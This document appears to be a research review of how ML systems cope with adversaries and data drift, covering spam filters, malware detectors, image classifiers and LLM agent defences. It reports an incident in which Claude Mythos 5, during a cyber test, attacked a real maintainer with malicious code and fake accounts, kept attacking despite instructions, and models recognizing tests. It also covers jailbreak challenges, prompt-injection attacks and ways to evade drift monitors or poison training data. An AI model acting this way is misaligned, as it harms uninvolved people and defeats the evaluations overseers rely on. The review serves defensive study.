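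Many real attackers may also do no better than copying published attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks for each defence, sometimes had lower success rates than a blunt static attack, mostly when the defence was already weak. The benchmark counts only newly written attacks, so it can't reuse an old one that works better. *AutoDojo* concludes that, in such cases, an average attacker with the benchmark's budget would find it hard to improve on the static attack, but that someone with more resources might.

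Tests with very strong attackers can overstate everyday risk. Nasr and colleagues set out to establish whether a defence works, and did not study how hard it is to break. A 90% success rate therefore doesn't mean 90% of real attacks would succeed. The adaptive attackers in the study by He and colleagues also had unusually good information, since they could read everything the agent wrote and see whether the attack had worked. Someone who plants instructions on a web page may never learn what happened. Such an attacker might be able to practise on their own copy of the agent, but that takes time and money, which many attackers won't spend for a small reward.

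### Public trials and official testers

Human attackers in public trials often find weaknesses that automated attacks miss. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, while the static attack succeeded in none. The participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Sandwiching.

Some safeguards have done much better. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, invited outsiders to attack a prototype that used separate classifiers to screen questions and answers. It offered a reward for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all harmful requests. In early 2025 it reported that 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months without finding one. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use. Anthropic then invited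 the public to attack an improved version for a week in February 2025. Four people got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The prototype's record is good evidence that skilled people needed a long time to break it. But like other measures of effort, it does not limit what later attackers can do with better methods. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems". In October it reported mixed results for a different kind of safeguard, which removes dangerous material from the training data of openly available protein models. The filtering worked, but its effect might not last if someone trained the model further.

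### Models that recognize a test

A test can also mislead if the model can distinguish test cases from deployment cases and behaves differently during the test. This difference violates the assumption of exchangeability needed to predict later behaviour from a test score, which is that shuffling the test and deployment cases together would not change their joint distribution.

Suppose model A misbehaves in 20% of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 90% of tests. Testers will measure a 2% rate of misbehavior. Model B never recognizes a test and misbehaves in 5% of tasks, both in tests and in real use. Model A looks safer in testing, although it misbehaves four times as often in real use.

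An incident in July 2026 led AISI to investigate this problem. During a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked people who had nothing to do with the exercise. According to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, but caused no real-world harm. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. In the most serious run, the model had described the people it was attacking as simulated.

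Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the scenario in a simulation, starting just before the attack. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, although when asked separately it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. After the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Asking the model what it thought of the attack would therefore have been a poor way to predict its behaviour. Work by He and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale, when agents described a planted instruction as untrusted and then carried it out.

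Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The researchers can't tell how much of this improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, a test of whether it would respect its limits, in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often.

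Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might behave more carefully if it believed that real people were involved. The evidence of recognition for all these models comes mainly from the reasoning they write as they work, which may leave things out. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the test was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time, far more often than it had mentioned one unprompted.

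If a model can recognize a test, the test has to be made harder to tell apart from real use. Stronger attackers would not solve this problem, because it does not come from someone studying the model and choosing inputs to defeat it. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it detected the simulation too often, and they are working on more realistic simulations.

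## Can monitoring and retraining tell the two apart and cope with both?

Tests before release can't cover changes that haven't happened yet, so engineers also monitor a model while it is in use. When its accuracy falls or its inputs change, they usually collect newer cases and retrain it. Much of this practice assumes that nobody is interfering. An opponent can violate three common assumptions of drift-handling methods, which Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022) list in *Learn to Adapt*: that new data is of high quality, that engineers know in advance what kind of drift to expect, and that feedback arrives immediately.

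### Watching inputs, errors and confidence

One common monitor compares recent inputs with older ones. It takes a sample, or window, from each period and applies a two-sample test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single numerical feature. It looks for the value at which the two windows differ most:

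D = the largest value of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

Here F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of cases in each window with a value of x or less. Suppose an email service compares the length of 1,000 emails from last week with 1,000 from this week. The largest gap is at 500 characters: 40% of last week's emails were no longer than that, against 47% of this week's, so D is 0.07. For windows of n and m cases, the difference is significant at the 5% level if:

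D > 1.36 × √[(n + m) / (n × m)]

The limit here is 0.061, so the monitor raises an alarm. With 100,000 emails in each window, the limit would be 0.006, and a change of one percentage point would trigger an alarm even if it made no difference to the filter. Monitoring many features causes more false alarms. At the 5% level, testing 1,000 unchanged features would raise about 50.

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) point out in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that testing features one at a time also misses changes in how they combine. For example, "free" and "meeting" could each appear in 10% of emails whether the two words always occur together or never do.

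Input monitors need no labels, but they can't detect a change in what the labels should be. If subscribers start reporting a newsletter they once wanted, the emails look the same as before. In simulated data streams, Barboza and colleagues found that this kind of drift can reduce accuracy while the distribution of inputs stays the same.

A monitor that tracks the error rate would catch the newsletter problem, but only once labels arrive, which in fraud detection can take weeks. Labelling everything quickly by hand is unrealistic, since Kuppa and Le-Khac estimate that even 0.01% of a day's web data would take analysts eight hours of continuous work. *ActDroid* (2024), a paper on Android malware, found that ignoring the delay can also mislead engineers, because modelling choices that look good with immediate labels may not hold up when labels come late.

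Engineers can monitor the model's confidence. Sethi and Kantardzic developed a method called MD3, which counts the cases that fall near the decision boundary, where the classifier is least certain. A sudden rise sets off an alarm. MD3 needs no labels and isn't triggered by many changes that don't affect the classifier's decisions, but it can't detect errors that the classifier makes confidently.

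### Looking for the cause of an alarm

The choice of monitor can bias the diagnosis. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) distinguishes "real drift", a change in P(y | x), from "virtual drift", a change in P(x) alone. Error monitors classify every alarm as real drift, although errors can also rise because difficult inputs have become more common. Input monitors can report only virtual drift. Oda proposes a monitor that measures the two separately and reports the type of drift with each alarm, so that engineers don't use labels for retraining when only the inputs have changed.

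Analysts can't tell from the type of shift alone whether somebody is reacting to the model. A spammer who invents a new misspelling mainly changes which inputs occur, since the message is still spam. A spammer who imitates business email changes the probability that a message worded like business email is spam. Both changes could also happen for reasons unrelated to the filter.

A change found only in malicious cases is only weak evidence of an attack. Finding the same change in legitimate cases is more informative, because a holiday or a new email program is then a more likely cause than an attack.

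Timing can be stronger evidence of adaptation if tricks repeatedly disappear soon after updates that detect them, though a single coincidence proves little. Signs that attackers are testing files against detectors are more direct evidence. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, cites research showing that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanners and modify them until no product detects them. A series of nearly identical files, each detected by fewer products than the last, would suggest that a developer is adapting, though perhaps to somebody else's detector.

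Inputs may also move towards the decision boundary. An unexplained excess of cases just below the threshold would be suspicious, because the spammers in Dalvi and colleagues' game stop changing their messages at that point. But an attacker who can make a few more changes can move well past the boundary and leave no such pattern.

The remaining clue is whether customers running different versions of the detector see different malware. If new malware reaches only customers who have installed the latest version, attackers may be reacting to that version. However, customers who update promptly may differ from the rest in size, country or line of business, and attract different malware for those reasons.

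### Assigning models at random

Random assignment would remove that last difficulty. Suppose an email service gives half its accounts, chosen at random, a filter f based on message text, and the other half a filter g based only on the sender's address. Tax season and new products affect both halves equally. Under the counterfactual test, passive shift means Q(f) = Q(g), and the service can now observe both.

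After a month, say, 6% of the spam sent to the first group misspells "refund", compared with 2% of the spam sent to the second. With 5,000 independent messages in each group, that gap is about ten times the standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation, and spammers are probably responding to f. In practice, one spammer may send thousands of messages, so the service should count campaigns instead.

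This argument rests on the logic of randomized trials, not on results from a deployed system. A difference between the two groups is stronger evidence than the lack of one, because spammers reacting to f could send the same disguised message to everyone, which would change the spam that both groups receive. The service would also have to give half its customers the worse filter during the trial.

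Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, suggests a different use of randomness, again based on argument rather than experiment. If a detector makes its decisions partly at random, an attacker who finds a blind spot can't exploit it unnoticed forever. If each attempt has a 2% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of making 100 attempts without one is about 13%. The randomness also lowers accuracy on ordinary cases.

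### Drift that stays below the alarm

An opponent can avoid many monitors by changing slowly. In the email example, suppose spammers alter the length of another 2% of the mail each week. A monitor that compares each week with the last would usually stay below its limit of 0.061, even though 40% of the mail would have changed after 20 weeks. Kuppa and Le-Khac describe an attacker who controls some of the sensors in an industrial plant and gradually shifts their readings, so that the security system records the false readings as normal.

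A fixed sample from the past would reveal slow change, but it too has gaps. Hinder and colleagues worked out which changes different arrangements of windows miss, even with unlimited data:

- Two adjacent windows of equal length that slide forward together miss any pattern that repeats once per window, because both always contain the same mix.
- A sliding window compared with a fixed early sample misses a repeating pattern if its average matches the early sample.
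- A sliding window compared with all earlier data misses changes in the initial reference period, if the data then stay constant at the average for that period.

A fraudster who attacks every Monday would not set off a monitor that compares each seven days with the previous seven, although the monitor might detect the start of the attacks. Experiments on artificial streams of 1,000 cases agreed almost perfectly with the theory. On a repeating pattern, the smallest p-value from the monitor with two sliding windows was between 0.27 and 0.39 in 80% of runs, far above any usual alarm level. A monitor that used all earlier data detected the same pattern in all or nearly all runs.

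Engineers can combine monitors with different window lengths, so that a change goes undetected only if every monitor misses it. They can also deliberately choose a window length that makes a monitor ignore harmless changes. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where demand follows daily and weekly cycles. Their monitor reacted to weekends when it used one-day windows, but mainly to the leak when it used one-week windows. One-week windows would also hide an attacker who kept to a weekly schedule.

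### Getting past a classifier and a drift detector

Some malware systems send the most unfamiliar files to a human analyst. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (University of Toronto, August 2026), Yang, Lie and Papernot tested attacks on such a system. To succeed, a malicious file had to pass the classifier as benign and avoid being one of the files, usually 500, that the drift detector picked for inspection. The attackers knew 10% of the training data. They trained substitute models on it and searched for a single set of changes that would disguise any malicious file.

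Against the classifier alone, attackers succeeded more often with larger changes. On Windows files, their success rate rose from about 78% with the smallest changes to between 95% and 100% with the largest. When a drift detector called CADE was added, making an already large change even larger could reduce the attackers' overall success. CADE measures how far a file is from the centre of each known class, and heavily altered files looked unlike anything in the training data.

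CADE also made the effect of poisoning less predictable. The attackers added their disguise to benign files and let the defender train on them with correct labels, so that the classifier would associate the disguise with benign software. Adding more of these files sometimes made the attack less successful, because CADE learned to place files with the disguise further from ordinary benign ones.

A second detector, Transcendent, measures distance from a decision boundary. A strange file can be far from that boundary on the benign side, so large changes that CADE would flag could still get past Transcendent. Yang and colleagues conclude that attackers must match their substitute model to the detector. A drift detector is therefore an obstacle to crude attacks, but less so when the attacker knows which detector is in use.

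The analyst in this study also had plenty of time, enough to inspect 500 files, or about 8% of the Windows files in the test month. *CITADEL* (2025), a paper on Android malware, puts the number of new malicious samples at nearly 300,000 a month. Inspecting 8% of those would mean looking at about 24,000 files every month.

### A second model that attackers can't query

Sethi and Kantardzic designed a monitor specifically to detect attacks by adversaries who probe the classifier. They rank the input features by importance and assign them alternately to two models. The visible model makes every decision that users see, while a hidden model classifies the same inputs using the other features. The two mostly agree on ordinary data. An attacker who probes the system can learn which features affect the visible model, but nothing about how the hidden one uses its own. Attack inputs therefore tend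 to fool only the visible model, and a rise in disagreement triggers an alarm.

When that happens, the system requests labels for a batch of recent cases and retrains both models only if accuracy has actually fallen. Sethi and Kantardzic tested this on streams of 100,000 cases with five successive simulated attacks, each aimed at the latest model. The attackers avoided the region where the classifier was uncertain. The table gives average accuracy.

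| Data | Never retrained | Confidence monitor (MD3) | Hidden model | Every case labelled at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 55% | 55% | 91% | 95% |
| Mouse movements of people and bots | 55% | 55% | 97% | 98% |
| Phishing web pages | 51% | 62% | 95% | 96% |
| Handwritten digits | 53% | 73% | 94% | 95% |

MD3 raised no alarms on two of the four streams and only two on each of the others. The hidden model detected all five attacks on every stream, with labels for 5% of the cases. Disagreement between models also helped to choose which cases to label. In a test on artificial data where a tenth of cases were malicious, a random 5% sample of a batch, chosen for labelling, was 8% malicious. Drawing half of the sample from cases where the models disagreed raised the malicious share to 48%, and the F1 score rose from 0.65 to 0.86.

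These attackers did not know that a hidden model existed, and the method needs data with enough useful features to train two good models. Reassigning features between the two models at each retraining gave slightly better accuracy, but it moves some hidden features into the visible model, where a patient attacker could learn about them. An alarm still doesn't prove an attack, since a natural change in how features correlate could also make the models disagree.

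### Retraining when nobody reacts

Retraining works well against passive shift if someone supplies the labels. Active learning reduces the number of labels needed by choosing which cases an analyst should label, usually those the model is least sure about. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) reported that the F1 score of a classifier trained on one year of Android apps fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months, and they developed a version of active learning for such apps.

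One malware detection system uses a trained encoder to turn each app into a list of numbers. The encoder places members of the same malware family very close together, other malware fairly close, and benign apps far away. For each new app, the system provisionally accepts the classifier's answer and calculates how badly it fits the known labels of the most similar training apps. The apps with the worst fit go to an analyst. An app from a new malware family, for example, may fit badly because its neighbours include both malicious and benign apps.

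In the main test, Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on apps from 2012 and updated it every month. A classifier they never updated missed an average of 38% of malware over the whole period. The table compares their method with a simpler one, a linear classifier that receives labels for the apps it classifies with the least confidence.

| Labels per month | Malware missed, 2013–2018, linear | Malware missed, 2013–2018, new method | Malware missed, 2020–2021, linear | Malware missed, 2020–2021, new method |
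|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17% | 15% | 49% | 28% |
| 100 | 15% | 14% | 43% | 27% |
| 200 | 14% | 9% | 40% | 28% |
| 400 | 13% | 8% | 35% | 21% |

For the earlier period, 200 labels a month covered about 5% of the apps. The new method needed 50 labels a month to keep the average F1 score above 0.89, while the best older method needed 400. On the later apps, which come from a separate collection, even 400 labels left a fifth of the malware undetected. *ActDroid* reports a similar reduction in labels, of up to 76%, and found that active learning also made up for accuracy lost when labels arrived late.

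Chen and colleagues simulated the analyst with VirusTotal labels collected long afterwards, so the labels were available immediately and were probably better than a real analyst could have given at the time. No malware author was reacting to their classifiers, so this is evidence about passive shift.

A cheaper option is to let the model label new data itself. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier system, DroidEvolver, that did this and soon began to corrupt its own training data, even without an attacker. *ADAPT* (2025), a method that also learns from its own labels, leaves protection against targeted poisoning as an open problem.

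Engineers can also choose whether to retrain on a fixed schedule or wait for an alarm. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) calls the second option drift-aware retraining. Waiting saves work but gives an opponent some control over the timing. He can delay an update by staying below the alarm threshold, or set off the alarm when he has poisoned data ready.

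### How correctly labelled spam ruined a filter

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter, through its training data. They assumed that an organization retrains it regularly on the mail it receives. The attacker sends spam, and the organization correctly labels it as spam. SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam). With equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages in training, the score is roughly:

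score = spam messages with the word / all messages with the word

Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a client's name appears in 10 legitimate messages and no spam, giving it a spam score of 0. An attacker then sends 101 messages, each containing a huge list of words that includes the name. Once these are added to the training set as spam, the name's score rises to about 0.91. The score of a common word on the list, such as "meeting", which appeared in 250 legitimate messages and 50 spam ones, rises only from 0.17 to 0.37. The attack therefore has the largest effect on the scores of uncommon words that had most clearly identified legitimate mail.

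Nelson and colleagues tested this on 10,000 emails, half of them spam. They filled attack messages with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an online discussion network. When these messages made up 1% of the training set, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Users would then have to search their spam folders or turn the filter off, and either way they would see more spam.

The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the attack messages were so long. At 2% of the training set, they contained over six times as many words as all the other mail combined. A limit on message length would stop this version, though an attacker could spread the words over more messages.

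A second attack aimed to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sent spam containing words that the bid was likely to contain. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words and added 300 messages to a training set of 5,000 changed the classification of 60% of the target emails. Results for smaller attacks are less certain. When the attacker guessed half the words and sent 100 messages, the success rate was 32% in the original paper but nearly 100% in Barreno's thesis, published the same year.

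Reject On Negative Impact, one of two defences Nelson and colleagues tried, trains small filters with and without each new message and discards the message if it makes accuracy much worse. It detected every word-list message and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not detect messages aimed at a particular bid, because the email they harm has not arrived yet.

The other defence reset the filter's thresholds after each training run, on the theory that the attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail. Legitimate mail no longer went into the spam folder. But the filter marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack messages were only 1% of the training set, so users would still have had to sort it themselves.

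More careful labelling would not have helped, since every label was correct. The opponent influenced the filter by choosing messages for it to learn from. A large email provider is harder to poison than a small organization, because an attacker must send far more mail to make up 1% of its training data, but spammers already send mail in bulk.

### Defences that update continually

Some recent defences for language-model agents learn from each successful attack without retraining the model. In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) use a language model to judge each finished task. If the agent did something harmful, the system writes a short rule describing the warning signs and the right response. Before later tasks, it retrieves the most relevant rules and adds them to the agent's instructions.

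The tests used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and two attacks that revise their wording after each reply. The table gives the attack success rates alongside those for the best of four existing defences in each case.

| Model and attack | No defence | Best existing defence | Self-updating defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
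| GLM-5.2, AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2, X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3, AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3, X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

The advantage is large on DeepSeek but small in three of the other four comparisons. One possible reason is that the system learns only from successful attacks, so it has fewer examples when the model fails less often. The tests also favour a defence that learns from past attacks, because each method attacked one request after another in similar ways. If an attacker saved a new method for one valuable target, the defence would have no earlier examples of it.

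The judge and the agent were copies of the same model, so an attack that misleads both would produce no rule. A memory that grows from experience can also be poisoned. Le and colleagues cite work in which planted experiences compromised agents in later sessions.

Retraining also doesn't fix weaknesses in a model's design. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (*More Is Never Less*, 2026) kept retraining Android malware detectors over a 30-month test period while simulated attackers added harmless code to malicious apps. Many detectors add up evidence as naive Bayes does, so this "good word" trick works on them however recent their training data is. The researchers' own detector, MalSets, keeps the strongest signals instead of a total, and nothing an attacker adds can lower its malware score. None of the five families of attack they tried evaded it, but they did not test attacks that remove or obscure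 code.

MalSets was part of the same retraining programme. It needed retraining because 85% of the distinct features in the dataset's test period had never appeared in the training year. The MalSets design blocked one known method of attack, while retraining dealt with new apps.

### When a fast response is enough

Search and repair times also show when repairing a model after each attack is better than leaving a robust model alone. If attackers need time s to find a new method and defenders need time r to notice and fix it, the share of attacks that succeed is about:

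r / (s + r)

If the robust model permanently lets through 10% of attacks and attackers need nine days to find each new method, the repaired model does better as long as defenders respond to each method in less than a day. If an automated attacker needs only an hour, defenders have to respond in less than seven minutes.

At Hotmail, training a filter took an hour and spammers needed up to a week to adapt, so fewer than 1% of attacks would succeed if training were the only delay. But if noticing the attack and collecting labels takes a day, about 12% would succeed, which is slightly worse than the robust model. Responses to new malware have sometimes been slow. Barreno reports that antivirus companies took more than seven hours on average to produce a signature for the MyDoom.BB virus in 2005, and the slowest finished about 17 hours after the quickest.

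The calculation also treats all successful attacks as equally harmful. A fast response works well against spam, where an attack that succeeds for an hour delivers some unwanted advertisements. It helps much less when an agent guards a company's secrets, because one successful attack may be enough to leak them, and a later repair can't undo the leak.

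## Does robustness to one bring robustness to the other?

MalSets needed both a special design and retraining. A single defence would be simpler, and it is reasonable to expect that one should exist, because attackers and ordinary change both give a model inputs unlike its training data. A model that had learned what really makes a file malicious should cope with unfamiliar files from either source.

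Robust optimization puts this idea into mathematical form. Engineers specify a set U of distributions that the model might face, and choose the model that does best on the worst of them:

f* = the f that minimizes the largest L(f, Q), over all Q in U

L(f, Q), the average loss of model f on distribution Q, doesn't depend on why the data might move to Q. If the set U included both next winter's weather and everything an attacker could do, one model would be prepared for both. But any formal guarantee covers only U, and engineers usually have to keep U small to make the calculation possible. Experiments can show whether some of the protection extends beyond U.

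### Mistakes in noise and mistakes under attack

Image classifiers can fail after changes too small for a person to notice. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that these failures, which surprised many researchers, should be expected because the same classifiers occasionally make mistakes on images with random noise.

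We can make noisy copies of a picture that the classifier gets right by adding to each of its n pixel values a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each copy is typically about σ√n from the original, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The classifier gets some share μ of these copies wrong.

For a linear classifier, all the errors lie beyond a flat boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry a picture across it, and that part has a standard deviation of σ however many pixels there are. The distance from the original picture to the nearest error is therefore:

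d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard bell-curve variable falls below with probability μ. For a 1% error rate, it is −2.33. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so with σ at 0.1 the noisy copies are about 5.54 from the original. If 1% of them fool the classifier, an error lies only 0.23 from the original. As in the theorem of Miller and colleagues, an attacker can move straight along the direction that matters, which random changes mostly miss.

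Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several. For most test pictures, the nearest error they found was roughly as far away as the formula predicts. They also used a theorem that holds for any classifier: if the error rate in noise is μ, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. When σ is 0.1, a classifier can keep the typical noisy copy at least 0.5 from any error only if it gets no more than about three in ten million copies wrong. The theorem is about noisy copies, so it doesn't prove that an error lies close to the clean picture.

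If the argument is right, a defence against small attacks should also help with noise, and a defence against noise should help with small attacks. Adversarial training and training on noisy images each improved robustness to both. Several defences that other researchers had already broken did not improve robustness to noise, so a quick test with random noise would have given their designers a warning.

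However, adversarial training made the model worse at handling some other changes. On pictures with the most severe change in contrast, the adversarially trained model was 55% accurate and the ordinary one 85%. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy in simulated fog. Adding fog or changing the contrast alters all the pixels in a pattern, so the geometry of random noise doesn't apply to these changes.

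### Photographs that nobody has altered

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested whether resistance to artificial changes helps with natural ones. They ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Because a more accurate model usually does better on new pictures too, they measured how far each model exceeded expectations:

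effective robustness = accuracy on new pictures − accuracy predicted from the old score

Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on the new test minus the accuracy predicted from its score on the old test. The prediction comes from a line fitted to ordinary models. If models that score 80% on the old test usually score 68% on the new one, a model that scores 80% on the old test and 71% on the new one has an effective robustness of 3 points.

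On the ImageNet replication by Recht and colleagues, models' effective robustness had a correlation of 0.24 with their resistance to simulated noise, blur and weather, and −0.05 with their resistance to adversarial attacks. A model's resistance to attack was therefore almost useless for predicting whether it would do better than expected on a new set of ordinary photographs.

There were exceptions. Adversarially trained models exceeded expectations by an average of 6.7 points on one collection of neighbouring video frames and 4.9 on another, perhaps because the differences between frames resemble the small changes used in training. But adversarial training also lowered their ordinary accuracy, and those based on ResNet-50, a common network, still scored 8.5 and 0.7 points below the plain version on the two collections. On drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, one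 adversarially trained model exceeded expectations by 22.7 points and beat its plain counterpart by 5.7.

More varied training data was the only measure that helped with several natural shifts, but it didn't help reliably. In the best case, it reduced the accuracy drop on the replication from 8.6 points to 7.5. One model trained on about 300 times the usual amount of data showed no improvement.

Taori and colleagues also tested models on ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 did little better than chance on it. Among more accurate models, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Ordinary gains in accuracy can therefore bring large gains on a fixed test designed to defeat an older model.

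### When the pictures and the attacks both change

An attacker may also strike after the data have shifted. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 models trained to resist attack. One group of tests used the familiar attack on pictures from 23 natural and simulated shifts. The other used the original pictures with six kinds of attack that the models had not trained on. The table gives accuracy under attack for some of the CIFAR-10 models, which had trained against changes to each pixel value of up to about 3% of its full range.

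| Training method | Familiar attack, original pictures | Familiar attack, shifted pictures | New attacks, original pictures | Rank on the first test | Rank on the other two combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% | 1 | 2 |
| AS | 69.5% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 2 | 1 |
| HAT | 60.9% | 35.1% | 30.2% | 22 | 57 |
| HE | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% | 70 | 3 |
| FBF | 43.3% | 25.3% | 24.8% | 111 | 112 |

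CIFAR-10 models of this type lost an average of 18 points when the images shifted and 18 when the attacks changed. ImageNet models lost an average of 27 and 22 points, respectively. The most robust models tended to lose the most, though they usually kept their lead. HAT fell in the ranking largely because it lost 46 points under attack on images with random noise, compared with an average of 9 for all the models. HE rose because it withstood the new attacks unusually well.

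Models' scores on the original and shifted data again lay close to a line for many shifts. Li, Wang and colleagues extended the line to predict that existing methods would never exceed 43% accuracy under attack on shifted ImageNet pictures. Extra data, larger models and most other techniques they tested made little difference, although a few forms of adversarial training seemed able to beat the prediction.

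Protection against several attacks at once was weaker still. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. Every model did worse than random guessing against the attack that lowered its accuracy most.

These studies are from 2020 to 2023, and most of their models are small by present standards. The exact figures probably don't carry over to large pretrained models, because these learn from much more varied data, the one measure that helped Taori and colleagues' models with several shifts. But size alone may not solve the problem. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) found that models, including large pretrained ones, could handle a mild shift well and fail under a slightly stronger shift of the same kind. Adapting the large pretrained models to the shift they handled poorly improved their robustness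 more generally.

### Attacks on an ageing malware detector

Malware detectors face both threats at once. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) examines how age affects a detector's resistance to attack, using Android apps from 2008 to 2020 divided by year. The collection has 78,137 apps run on real devices and 63,991 run on an emulator, software that imitates a phone. The researchers trained seven kinds of classifier under three protocols:

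- train and test on apps from the same year;
- train on one year and test on later years without any update;
- retrain each year on all the apps so far and test on later ones.

To create attacks, they trained a simple substitute model, or surrogate, on the same data. They worked out which changes to an app's features would fool the surrogate, then tried those changes on the real targets. The main attack changed four or five features on average.

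Accuracy under attack tended to fall further below its same-year level as the gap between training and use grew. For models that were never updated, the rank correlation between the gap and the loss was between 0.56 and 0.76 (1 would mean that every longer gap brought a larger loss). The table shows average results for apps run on real devices. Static features are permissions and similar declarations, and dynamic features are counts of the requests an app makes to the operating system.

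| Features and training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Points lost under attack since the training year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, never updated | 86.1% | 59.6% | 9.6 |
| Static, retrained on all earlier years | 87.4% | 61.5% | 1.4 |
| Dynamic, never updated | 78.2% | 77.3% | 16.9 |
| Dynamic, retrained on all earlier years | 69.3% | 66.6% | 18.7 |

Retraining helped with static features but hurt with dynamic ones, even without an attack. The emulator results follow the same pattern. Even with static features, the attack reversed 24% of correct decisions after retraining, up from 18% before, so retraining seems to have helped mainly with drift.

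The results for dynamic features are weak evidence that drift makes attacks easier. The attack reversed well under 1% of the never-updated models' correct decisions, so most of the accuracy they lost "under attack" would have been lost without it. The results for static features are better evidence, because accuracy under attack sometimes fell more steeply than ordinary accuracy. A plausible explanation is that drift moves malware closer to the decision boundary. An app that once scored five points above a detector's threshold might score one point above it a few years later. The detector would still catch it, but an attacker would have less to disguise.

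The researchers ran all the attacks in feature space, changing lists of features rather than the apps themselves. Some of the altered lists may not match any app that installs and works. On the other hand, an attacker who aimed at the target model instead of a surrogate might do more damage. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* therefore reports an association between age and weakness under attack, without claiming that drift caused it.

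### Two attacks on a detector built for drift

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested AdvDA, a Windows malware detector designed to keep up with change. It turns each file into an image and learns features that look alike in old and new files. The researchers updated it every month with 500 labelled files from that month and tested it on the next month's malware.

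They used two attacks. The first slightly changes all the pixels of the image, with full knowledge of the model. The second, MalGuise, rewrites the program without changing what it does, by routing some of its internal calls through added code. It needs only the detector's score for each attempt. Both attacks adapt to the model they target. The table shows results for the stronger of two versions of the pixel attack.

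| What the defence trained on | Pixel attacks that succeed | Rewriting attacks that succeed | Malware caught, no attack | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.2 |
| Weaker pixel attacks | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.9 |
| Stronger pixel attacks | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.9 |
| Rewritten recent malware | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.8 |
| Rewritten old and recent malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.4 |

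Adapting to drift gave no protection against pixel attacks, and neither did training on rewritten malware. Training on pixel attacks made no clear difference to the success rate of rewriting attacks, which varied by several points from month to month. Protection didn't reliably extend even to a stronger version of the same attack. Training on the weaker pixel attack cut that attack's success rate to 3.2%, but the stronger version still succeeded three times in four.

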